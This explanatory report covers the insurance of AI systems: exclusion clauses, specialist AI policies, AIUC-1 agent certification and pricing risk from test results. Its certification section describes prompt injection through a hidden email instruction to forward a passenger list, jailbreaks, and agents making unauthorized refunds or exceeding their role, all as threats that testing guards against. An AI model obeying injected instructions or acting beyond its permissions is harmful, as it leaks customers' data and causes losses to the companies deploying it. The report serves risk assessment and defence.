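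*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025) instead proposes regulation that requires companies to test and audit AI systems and report the harm those systems cause, without waiting for insurers to develop their own methods. The federal government did not pass a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the roundtable. California moved sooner on AI, adopting a law in September 2025 that requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards against them (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025).

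Trout supports the California law too, and he wants the industry to standardize and share its incident data. An AI insurer could use such data to identify which features of a system matter most, as the Californian tank study identified age.

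## Which AI losses insurers cover and exclude

An insurer can reward a company for testing its AI only if the policy covers the losses that testing might prevent. In late 2026 most of that coverage was still "silent", meaning that policies neither explicitly included nor excluded AI losses. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, cites an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is covered this way. CSIS gives the same figure for AI agents, citing a July 2026 report by AIUC. Aon co-wrote that report, so both figures probably come from the same estimate.

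Insurers have little chance to reward testing under silent coverage, because they may not know that a customer uses AI. According to CSIS, a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market found that underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI.

### One mistake, several policies

National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* examines how a medical practice's insurance policies apply to a single mistake. An AI scribe, which writes up consultations, invents an important detail in a patient's notes. The physician doesn't notice, and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis.

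The practice would first claim under its professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in the services it provides. A physician who overlooks an error in the notes has committed ordinary malpractice, so the policy should pay unless it has an AI exclusion. If the scribe's notes had filled in a prescription automatically and nobody had checked it, the insurer might dispute whether the policy applied.

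General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The patient's death is a bodily injury, but the practice's general liability policy excludes professional services, so it would probably pay nothing. The practice's cyber policy covers data breaches and network security failures, so it probably wouldn't pay either, though the wording of cyber policies varies a great deal.

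Directors' and officers' insurance protects executives against claims about how they ran the company. It would not normally pay the patient's family, but it might pay if shareholders claimed that the directors had managed AI risks badly or misled them about those risks. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) discusses both kinds of claim.

The practice could also seek compensation from the scribe's vendor, whose own policy presumably covers AI errors. But AI vendors typically cap their liability at 12 months of fees, according to CSIS. Under such a cap, a practice that paid $6,000 a year could recover no more than $6,000.

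General liability insurance would not have covered the school's claim against Larkfield even without an AI exclusion, because the school lost money but nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. Larkfield depends on its errors-and-omissions policy for this claim, so an AI exclusion in that policy would matter far more to it.

If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim's cyber policy may well pay, according to the law firm Stewarts, because such policies usually cover unauthorized access whoever or whatever is responsible. The agent's operator has weaker protection, because its cyber policy may not cover attacks on others and its errors-and-omissions insurer will generally want evidence that the operator itself did something wrong.

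How much the insurer pays can also depend heavily on how the policy counts events. Suppose Larkfield's agent gives 100 customers the same wrong terms and each loses $8,000. If the policy treats this as one event, Larkfield pays a single $10,000 deductible and the insurer pays the remaining $790,000. If each customer's loss is a separate event, every loss falls below the deductible and Larkfield pays the whole $800,000.

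CSIS is more pessimistic about coverage, citing a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. The table compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But each type of policy covers only certain losses, so the table would show 98 exclusions even if each risk were fully covered by exactly one type of policy. The real gap is the risks that no policy covers, and CSIS says there are some.

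### The exclusion clauses

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which grades towns' fire protection, also writes standard policy forms for American insurers. Its parent company is Verisk. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes:

| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes |
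|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. The definition covers Larkfield's agent, the medical scribe and, arguably, predictive text.

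Insurers may invoke an AI exclusion even when the link between the AI and the loss is weak. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the example of an engineering drawing prepared with AI that contains an error. If a structure fails, the insurer may argue that the exclusion applies even though the project's staff reviewed and approved the drawing.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for directors', errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies applies to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. CSIS objects that a plaintiff could strip a defendant of coverage just by mentioning AI in the complaint. Hamilton Select's professional liability exclusion also applies to alleged use, but only by the policyholder. A consultant who relied in good faith on a client's AI-written report might therefore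 be covered under Hamilton's wording but not Berkley's.

Courts have not yet decided how broadly these clauses apply. They usually interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, so a very broad definition may be hard to enforce, according to National Law Review.

### Permission to exclude and actual exclusions

Most American insurers must file new policy forms with state regulators before using them. In April 2026 The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI losses. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have filed such exclusions.

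Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings, gives a much lower approval rate for January to April, just over 41 percent, with less than 1 percent rejected. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents, summarizes Insuraviews's data. Both rates could be right if most of the other filings were still pending. If regulators had approved 41 of every 100 filings and rejected one, they would have approved about 98 percent of those they had decided. In some states a form also counts as approved if the regulator doesn't object in time. Regulators' reasons for objecting included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI.

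The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that every state except Minnesota had at least one. The count mostly leaves out specialist insurers that do not have to file their forms, so the true total is probably higher.

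A filing in force allows the insurer to attach the exclusion to a policy but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, and it has said it has no current plans to use this one. Insurers often file a form to keep the option open and then apply it only to customers they consider risky. In July a Verisk executive who helped write the exclusions did not know how many insurers were using them. The 80 percent figure therefore does not measure the share of companies that have lost AI coverage.

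Verisk defends the exclusions by arguing that an underwriter who cannot exclude one uncertain risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. Brokers are resisting. In October 2026 John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh also told leading insurers that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposed one. A large client can threaten to switch insurers, but a small contractor may not even know that its policy has changed.

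The exclusions have continued to spread since the summer. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that they were appearing in general liability and errors-and-omissions policies. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. The main exception is cyber insurance, where insurers had not widely adopted AI exclusions by December, according to Stewarts.

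### Why insurers hesitate

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. They add detail to Klein's four conditions:

- **Actuarial:** whether losses are random, how large the biggest could be, how large they are on average, how often they happen, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer.
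- **Market:** whether premiums are adequate and coverage limits are acceptable.
- **Societal:** whether the coverage is legal and consistent with public policy.

The Geneva Association applied these criteria to generative AI in October 2025. CSIS reports that AI failed three of them, faced significant challenges on five and passed one. CSIS always lists the maximum loss and the information gap as failures, but names the third as average loss in one passage and loss frequency in another. It also says in one place that six criteria are at risk, not five.

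CSIS compares four cases to show that average losses are unpredictable: a C$812 award against Air Canada, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. No insurer would pool such different risks. An underwriter could estimate the average cost of wrong answers from travel agents' chatbots without knowing what a copyright settlement costs.

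Certification could help most with the information gap. Limiting the maximum loss is harder, because a thousand certified agents built on one model could still fail at the same time.

Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, another insurance-law scholar, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance.

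### Policies that name AI

Munich Re, a reinsurer, has sold its aiSure policy since 2018. The policyholder and the insurer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. If the agreed standard required Larkfield's agent to be right in 99 of 100 conversations, a fall to 96 could trigger a payment even if no customer sued. Munich Re offers limits of up to $50 million. It has itself evaluated at least one system, a mortgage-screening tool, before insuring it. The same measurement can help the insurer set the price and later decide whether it has to pay.

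Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's insurers, also covers poor performance, along with invented answers and regulatory violations, up to a limit of $25 million. AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage for AI agents, but requires them to be certified against its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside tests every quarter. Its customers include ElevenLabs, an AI voice company.

Testudo's policy, which went on sale in January 2026, pays for legal claims that others bring during the policy period over financial losses, injuries, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement and leaks of protected data. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Testudo planned to insure companies that use a vendor's AI, but not the vendors themselves or companies that customize a model. Testudo also promised customers no "invasive,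 time-consuming audits". A company could buy this policy without testing anything, so explicit AI coverage does not by itself reward safety.

AXA XL made nearly the opposite choice in 2024, with an addition to its cyber policies that covers companies developing or deploying their own generative AI models, but not those using services such as ChatGPT. CSIS thinks companies that control their models are easier to insure because an underwriter can check their training data and testing. If Larkfield used a vendor's agent unchanged, it could apply to Testudo but not to AXA XL.

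Other insurers are adding AI coverage to existing products. CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters now require customers to answer questions about how they govern their AI. Some of these additions cover very little. QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act only up to 2.5 percent of the policy limit, according to Tom's Hardware, which would be $25,000 for Larkfield. Chubb covers certain AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers at once.

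PYMNTS reports that annual premiums for separate AI policies range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, with limits from $2 million to $50 million. Premiums on the cheapest policies are too small to pay for much testing. About half the premiums in Hartford Steam Boiler's line of business went to inspection, but half of a $500 premium would buy very little of an engineer's time.

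China's government is trying to increase the supply of coverage. In March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. The guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves and name three regions for pilot schemes, including the Yangtze River Delta. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells a policy for copyright, portrait and reputation claims over AI-generated content. CSIS reports that premiums for all technology insurance grew by about 44 percent in 2025. The guidelines' stated aim is to speed up the use of new technology, so more coverage in China may not mean more testing.

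### What exclusion does to testing

An exclusion can make a company more careful, because it has to pay for its own mistakes. In the earlier example, careful testing cut a company's chance of a claim from 7 percent to 1 percent a year. If a claim costs $60,000 and Larkfield's insurer ignores testing, Larkfield pays only the $10,000 deductible, so testing saves it $600 a year. With an exclusion, Larkfield pays the whole $60,000, so testing saves it $3,600 a year.

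A policy priced by risk would give Larkfield the same $3,600 incentive to test, with $3,000 from a lower premium and $600 from the deductible. It would also ensure that the school was paid. Exclusion would leave Medlow uninsured and untested again.

Insuraviews' analysts expect some insurers to start restoring coverage for customers who disclose their AI use and open it to audit. That would give companies a direct reason to get certified.

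But an exclusion that nobody notices has no effect on testing. Most companies have not bought AI policies, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Customers who demand proof of insurance may also miss the exclusions. Gallagher warns that many public agencies still assume a contractor's standard general liability policy provides broad cover for injuries and damage. A contractor could show them a valid policy that excludes any accident involving generative AI.

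An agency could close this gap by explicitly requiring AI coverage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments do so when they buy from frontier developers. Small contractors would find the same rule difficult to meet. Trades Coverage found no separate policy from a state-licensed insurer that would replace the coverage they had lost.

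## How an AI agent is certified for insurance

To get coverage through AIUC, a company first has to get its AI agent certified against AIUC-1, the standard AIUC launched in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the requirements as they stood on 15 July 2026. There are 51, in six domains:

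| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Test whether attackers can manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers and unauthorized actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person to approve each important change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons |

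Each requirement has controls, the specific measures that satisfy it. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional. Its author, Limebear, writes marketing content for ElevenLabs, which holds the certificate.

Some entire requirements are also optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users pause or redirect the agent. A company could therefore certify an agent that users cannot interrupt, although it would still need a written plan for responding to serious failures.

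### From scoping to certificate

Suppose Larkfield wants to certify its booking agent. It chooses an auditor accredited by AIUC. According to Sensiba, one of these auditors, the first steps are to define which agent to assess and review how it is built. Which requirements apply depends on what the agent can do. For example, an agent that writes software has to meet a requirement on secure code that would not apply to Larkfield's agent.

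AIUC's team then compares Larkfield's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures with the standard, according to Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited. The comparison produces a list of gaps for Larkfield to close. AIUC's team is also involved in closing them, so it may later test safeguards it recommended, much as UL's engineers retested the stove-pipe fitting they had helped to improve.

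Next, AIUC tries to make the agent fail by running simulated attacks and difficult requests against the live system. It bases the scenarios on real AI failures and reports pass and failure rates for each category of risk. New scenarios in the next round would show whether Larkfield had fixed the underlying weaknesses or only the answers its agent got wrong.

The auditor checks the evidence for the other controls and writes a report. BSI, a British certification company, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that this audit of governance, policies and processes is the part it carries out. A policy document can show that Larkfield designed a safeguard, but not that anyone uses it. AIUC draws the same distinction in its advice to banks, and lists activity logs, demonstrations and test results among the evidence that a control works in practice.

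AIUC says it issues the certificate after reviewing the assessment materials, so it makes the final decision. Limebear, however, writes that the auditor decides whether to issue it. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and an auditor checks the controls again after a year. The published requirements do not specify what happens if an agent fails a quarterly retest. If Larkfield's policy depended on the certificate, a failed retest could end its coverage just when its agent had become more likely to cause a loss.

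### Prompt injection

Larkfield's agent reads emails from customers. An attacker could send one with a hidden instruction to forward the passenger list for a school trip. This attack, called prompt injection, puts commands in text that the agent is only supposed to read, and it succeeds if the agent obeys them.

AIUC-1 requires outside testers to try such attacks at least every three months. The testers also attempt jailbreaks, which use persuasion or trickery to get a model to break its rules, and simulate malicious use of the agent's tools. Larkfield has to keep records of the test cases, methods and results, and assign someone to fix each problem by a deadline. Separate requirements cover filtering suspicious text before it reaches the model and alerting staff to attacks.

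The standard suggests classifying the attacks using a 2023 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute published a newer edition in March 2025, which AIUC cites elsewhere in the same submission.

The requirement has no numerical pass mark. Its wording would allow both an agent that resists 90 percent of attacks and one that resists 99 percent to comply, if the company records the failures and works on them. AIUC may apply its own threshold when deciding whether to certify an agent, but an underwriter would need to see the failure rates to tell the two agents apart.

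### Tool calls

A tool call is a command from the AI model to other software, such as a payment system. Under AIUC-1, Larkfield has to restrict its agent to approved tools, check the details of each call before carrying it out, limit the number and value of transactions, and keep a log. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional.

Outside testers then try to get the agent to take unauthorized actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its role. In AIUC's example, an agent attempts an unauthorized refund. The proof would be the permission settings, the transaction limits, the log of tool calls and the results of the outside test. AIUC advises banks to record an acceptance criterion for such a test, but its own standard does not specify one.

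Transaction limits are especially useful to an insurer because they cap the loss even if the agent misbehaves. With a limit of $2,000 a day, Larkfield's agent would have needed 15 days to issue the $30,000 in mistaken refunds from the earlier example, which would have given staff time to notice. An underwriter can check the limit in the agent's settings, as a tank insurer could check a tank's age.

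### False answers

AI models sometimes state invented information as fact, which is called hallucination. AIUC-1 requires safeguards against it, such as automatic fact-checking, warnings on uncertain answers and sources for factual claims. Showing users a confidence level is optional. Outside experts have to test for false answers at least every three months, and Larkfield has to keep their results and a record of its corrections.

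A tester might ask about the cancellation terms of 100 trips and compare the answers with the contracts. The standard does not set the number of questions or the acceptable share of wrong answers. If Larkfield gives the agent and the tester the same out-of-date list of terms, the agent will pass and customers will still get wrong answers.

Larkfield also needs a written plan, with a named person in charge, for handling false answers that cause customers substantial financial losses. AIUC suggests that the plan explain how to activate insurance coverage.

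### Where documents are enough

To meet the two requirements on society, Larkfield has to present the underlying model developer's results on whether the model can help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Monitoring its own agent for such misuse is optional. Relying on the developer's results is sensible for a travel agency, which has no way to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, but it means the certificate adds no independent check on the most dangerous kinds of misuse.

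The requirement to protect trade secrets also depends largely on documents. Its only mandatory control is guidance for users, such as telling employees not to enter confidential information. Technical measures to detect secrets in the agent's answers are optional. Many accountability requirements call for plans, policies and records, as one would expect.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns buyers that documents alone can satisfy controls in the safety and society domains. The warning applies more to the society domain, because three of the 12 safety requirements call for outside tests every quarter. These tests cover harmful answers, out-of-scope answers and other risks the company has identified. The usefulness of the third test depends on how well the company has identified its risks.

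Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, calls the safety domain "incredibly opaque and subjective". A tester can easily tell whether an agent made an unauthorized payment, but two careful testers might disagree about whether an answer was high-risk advice.

Logs are important documentary evidence because an insurer will need them after an accident. Larkfield has to record its agent's inputs, processing steps and outputs. A full record of how the agent passed work to other agents, and who approved what, is optional. Without that record, an insurer might struggle to establish what happened if several agents contributed to a loss. AIUC advises banks to rely on records of actions instead of the model's written explanation of its reasoning, since that explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

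### ElevenLabs and UiPath

On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced an insurance policy for AI voice agents based on AIUC-1. Its agents had undergone 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says the results confirm that the agents were robust, but it does not report how many tests they failed, and the total means little without that number.

The 5,835 tests could not have covered each of the more than three million voice agents that customers had deployed on the company's platform. Each customer gives its agent its own instructions and connections to other software. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are up to 75 percent of the way to certification, which implies that customers must do the rest. According to Limebear, the Italian property website Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests.

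Sharing safeguards between agents makes certification cheaper, but a flaw in one safeguard could affect every agent that relies on it. If those agents all take the same tests, the tests could miss the flaw in every one. AIUC warns that relying on a few testers or methods can produce "correlated false confidence". This would add to an insurer's accumulation risk, which is the risk of many claims arising from a single cause.

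UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, announced its AIUC-1 certification on 9 March 2026. UiPath (2026) reports that outside evaluators tested three of its products, including one that extracts information from documents, in more than 2,000 scenarios, looking for failures such as costly false answers, leaks of customer data and agents exceeding their authority. Schellman audited the policies and technical controls.

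ElevenLabs and UiPath report their totals in different units, one in tests and the other in scenarios, and a single scenario may contain several tests. The ElevenLabs total therefore does not show that its agents had a harder examination than UiPath's. ElevenLabs also helped with the standard's requirements for voice agents, and UiPath was a founding technical contributor to the standard before its own audit. Companies that build agents know how agents fail, but they also have an interest in requirements they can meet.

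### What the policy pays

The ElevenLabs policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Rune Kvist. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the policy can also cover agents that ElevenLabs's customers deploy. It is unclear whether each customer needs its own certificate first.

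The announcement does not say whether the policy includes first-party coverage, which Larkfield would need to recover its mistaken refunds.

ElevenLabs does not state its policy limit. AIUC offers coverage of up to $50 million, but ElevenLabs may have bought less. Traditional insurers back the policy, though ElevenLabs identifies them only as "leading insurers". Neither company explains in these accounts how much of a loss AIUC would bear. That share affects how much AIUC has to lose by certifying a dangerous agent.

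ElevenLabs does not give the price of its coverage or report that certification reduced it. AIUC requires certification before it offers coverage, so there may be no price for uncertified agents against which to measure a discount. AIUC could still charge less for agents with better test results, and Goldman reported at the launch that prices would reflect how safe a system was. The ElevenLabs announcement gives no evidence that AIUC has carried out this plan.

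Neither the ElevenLabs announcement nor AIUC's July 2026 submission contains data on claims or compares agents' safety before and after certification. ElevenLabs says the process made one customer's agent safer, but gives no figures.

AIUC could measure such an effect, but the usual order of work makes this difficult. Companies fix the gaps before the main technical tests, so those tests show only how an agent behaves after the fixes. AIUC would have to test each agent before and after the fixes, using different scenarios of the same difficulty. It would then have to check whether agents that failed less often in the tests also caused fewer losses in use.

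### Which agent the certificate covers

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent and which one to certify. AIUC's submission proposes a definition for banks and regulators to use, but AIUC's own requirements still lack one.

If Larkfield has one agent that answers questions about destinations and another that issues refunds, it could certify only the first, put the badge on its website and give customers the impression that both had passed. Schellman says that companies usually start with the agents that have the most autonomy, handle the most sensitive data or would cause the most serious consequences if they failed. That is good practice, but the company still chooses which agents to certify.

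Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Since the certificate reflects the annual audit, he also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has added AIUC-1 to its public registry of security certifications, which should make certificates easier to find. Buyers would still have to compare the certified system with the one they plan to use.

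An insurer can partly address this problem by writing a policy that names the certified agent and covers no others. Larkfield then gains nothing by insuring its harmless question-answering agent while its refund agent remains uncovered. Unlike the badge alone, such a policy gives Larkfield a financial reason to certify the agent most likely to cost it money.

AIUC similarly warns banks that a certificate for a vendor's system does not show that they have configured the agent properly. A bank may have connected the agent to other databases, allowed it to make larger payments or removed a step where an employee approves its decisions.

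### When the model changes

A new underlying model or even a small edit to an agent's instructions can change its answers. *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit*, by Fieldguide, a company that holds the certificate, gives constant changes to models and prompts as a reason for repeating the tests each quarter.

AIUC-1 also requires companies to decide in advance which changes need formal approval. These must include changing the model, making important changes to the agent's main instructions, and adding or removing safeguards. The company must name someone to approve each change, and must test the system internally before using it.

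For other changes, the standard gives a 10 percent change in test performance as an example of one that needs approval. An accurate agent could get much worse without reaching that threshold. If Larkfield's agent went from 99 correct answers in 100 to 90, its score would fall by just over 9 percent, but it would make ten times as many mistakes.

The requirements do not include an outside test immediately after a model change. If AIUC tested Larkfield's agent on 5 January and Larkfield switched models on 10 January, the next quarterly test might not happen until 5 April. At 1,000 conversations a week, the agent would handle about 12,000 in the meantime, with only Larkfield's own tests as evidence that the new model was safe.

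AIUC recommends a stricter approach for banks, in which a new model, prompt, tool or permission triggers a review of whatever the change affects, but not a full reassessment. An insurer's policy could likewise require Larkfield to report a change of model and pass a short outside test within a few days. However, these triggers are AIUC's advice to financial institutions, not AIUC-1 requirements.

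The standard changes as well. Resilient Cyber's earlier guide lists seven data requirements and nine security requirements, while the July 2026 text has eight and ten. The additions cover leaked passwords and other credentials, and the security of code written by agents. An underwriter who receives a certificate therefore also needs to know which version the auditor used.

### Other ways to assess an AI system

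ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. An auditor examines how the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its work. A company with good procedures could get this certificate even if one of its agents often gave wrong answers.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A particular AI agent and its controls | The organization's management of AI |
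| Testing of agents | Attacks and other technical tests every quarter | Not the purpose of the audit |
| Renewal | Full audit every year | Annual checks within a three-year cycle |
| Who accredits auditors | AIUC | Independent accreditation bodies |
| Link to insurance | Required for AIUC's coverage | No policy attached |

The management audit can find problems that an agent test would miss, such as a company losing track of how many agents it runs. Zeltser recommends checking whether a vendor has both certificates. UiPath has both, and Schellman audited it for each.

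ISO/IEC 42001 has more outside oversight. BSI, for example, is accredited for it by bodies in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain. A separate international standard, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025), sets out how certifiers should calculate audit time and when they should carry out special audits or suspend a certificate. An underwriter can therefore be more confident in how the auditor worked, but will learn less about how likely a particular agent is to cause a loss.

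Munich Re's aiSure policy links measurement and coverage more directly than either certificate does, because its contract includes the number that AIUC-1 omits. But the policy applies only to the agreed task, so Larkfield could not learn from it whether the same agent could resist a prompt injection.

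## Turning AI test results into a price

Larkfield's certificate shows that its agent passed, but an underwriter who has to set a premium needs to know how often the agent will fail in use and what the failures will cost. The calculation has this form:

premium = failures per year × chance that a failure becomes a claim × average claim + expenses + margin for uncertainty

The number of failures per year is the number of tasks the agent carries out multiplied by its failure rate. A test helps with some parts of the formula much more than with others:

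| Part of the price | What a test adds | Other evidence the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Nothing | Usage records |
| Failure rate | An estimate, if the test tasks resemble real ones | Failures in actual use |
| Chance that a failure becomes a claim | Very little | Claims records, liability law |
| Average claim | Some idea of the worst damage the agent can do | The cost of similar human mistakes |
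| Margin for uncertainty | A smaller margin after more tests | How many customers share the same model |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar formula. Its authors include Trout, of AIUC, and employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure, adjusts the result for the system's design, its sector and accumulation risk, and adds a profit margin. An insurer using it could easily count a safeguard twice. If a filter halves an agent's failures in the test, the lower probability already halves the price, and a further discount for having the filter would make the premium too low.

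Insurers usually estimate exposure from a customer's revenue or size, which can be badly wrong for AI. According to an AIUC analysis in the same report, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent over the two years. AIUC warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. If the pattern is right, an insurer that charged by revenue could have seen its AI claims quadruple in two years even as the average conversation became safer.

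### What 5,000 clean tests are worth

Bellcourt, an invented hotel chain, has an AI agent that handles a million conversations a year. A tester gives the agent 5,000 requests drawn at random from normal use and finds no false answers. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 5,000 correct answers is (1 − p)^5,000. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent. This is the 95 percent upper bound, because at any higher failure rate the tester would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. At 0.06 percent, the agent would fail in about 600 of its million conversations a year.

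Suppose that one failure in 20 leads to a claim and that the average claim costs $2,000. Six hundred failures, a cautious estimate, would cost the insurer $60,000. An underwriter who thought every failure rate equally likely before the test would now expect about one failure per 5,000 conversations, or 200 a year, costing $20,000. With $10,000 of expenses, the premium would be between $30,000 and $70,000, depending on how much of the $40,000 difference between the two estimates the insurer charges as a margin for uncertainty.

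More testing would reduce the margin. If the true failure rate is 0.02 percent, 50,000 tests would produce about ten failures. The upper bound on the rate would then be about 0.034 percent, and the cautious estimate of claims would fall from $60,000 to $34,000. Even if the insurer passed on the whole $26,000 reduction, the extra 45,000 tests would pay for themselves within a year only if they cost less than 58 cents each. That is feasible for automated tests but not for tests graded by an expert.

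The tests also leave out half of the calculation, including how often a failure leads to a claim. If one failure in five led to a claim, the expected cost of claims would be four times as high, with no change in the agent's answers.

### Why attacks do not give a failure rate

The 0.06 percent bound holds only if the tester drew the requests at random from normal use. A red team instead looks for the requests most likely to make the agent fail. Suppose 2 percent of its attacks on Bellcourt's agent succeed. If criminals try 100 attacks a year, about two might succeed. But if one of them publishes a working method and 10,000 people copy it, thousands of attacks might succeed. The red team's result would be 2 percent in both cases, because its test doesn't measure how often people will attack or which methods they will use.

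Even if the agent resists all 5,000 attacks, the insurer learns only that it resists the methods the red team thought of. The attacks may also be less varied than their number suggests. If the red team used 100 variations each of 50 methods, and variations of the same method tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 50 trials than 5,000. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 3/50, or 6 percent, even if real attackers chose from the same 50 methods. An insurer would have similar trouble converting ElevenLabs's 5,835 tests into a claims rate, even if the company had published the number of failures.

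Trout and colleagues want insurers to estimate the probability of a loss from performance evaluations, which test a system on ordinary tasks under realistic conditions, and to estimate its maximum severity from red teaming. They argue that an insurer faces a smaller tail risk if a red team makes sustained attempts to extract customer data from an agent and fails.

That gives the red team's result too much weight, because a better attacker might still get the data. An insurer can rely more on limits built into the system. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two", under which an agent may have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, accessing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. If an agent can read customers' emails and see the passenger list but can't send anything out, no email can make it forward the list to an attacker. The underwriter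 can check this in the agent's permissions, as with Larkfield's limit on refunds.

### Insuring a measured error rate

Munich Re's aiSure policy works because many AI systems do a single task whose results can later be checked. Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at the insurer Mosaic, gave The Royal Gazette examples such as a valuation model guaranteed to come within 10 percent of a property's sale price and a factory system guaranteed to detect 95 percent of defects. The insurer compares the model's predictions with what happened. Mosaic and Munich Re offer this kind of coverage together, and Reinsurance News reports that they can settle claims from performance data without a long investigation.

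Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. Underwriters first examine how the customer built the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data or poor procedures for updating it. They then use the model's past performance to estimate how likely it is to fall short. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by a Munich Re underwriter, adds that underwriters also look at stress tests and at how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. For example, a model that is 97 percent accurate overall might be much worse on one type of product.

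For the second step, Munich Re's researchers have worked on methods that do not depend on the model's inner workings. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) estimates the chance that the true value lies within a chosen distance of the model's prediction. The method is conformal prediction, which uses the model's errors on cases with known answers to estimate how far off new predictions will be. If a valuation model came within 10 percent of the sale price on 960 of 1,000 past sales, it would miss by more than that on about 4 percent of new sales, provided that they resemble the old ones. For models that sort things into categories, *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) compares conformal prediction with calibration, which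 adjusts a model's confidence scores so that, for example, predictions scored at 90 percent are right about 90 percent of the time.

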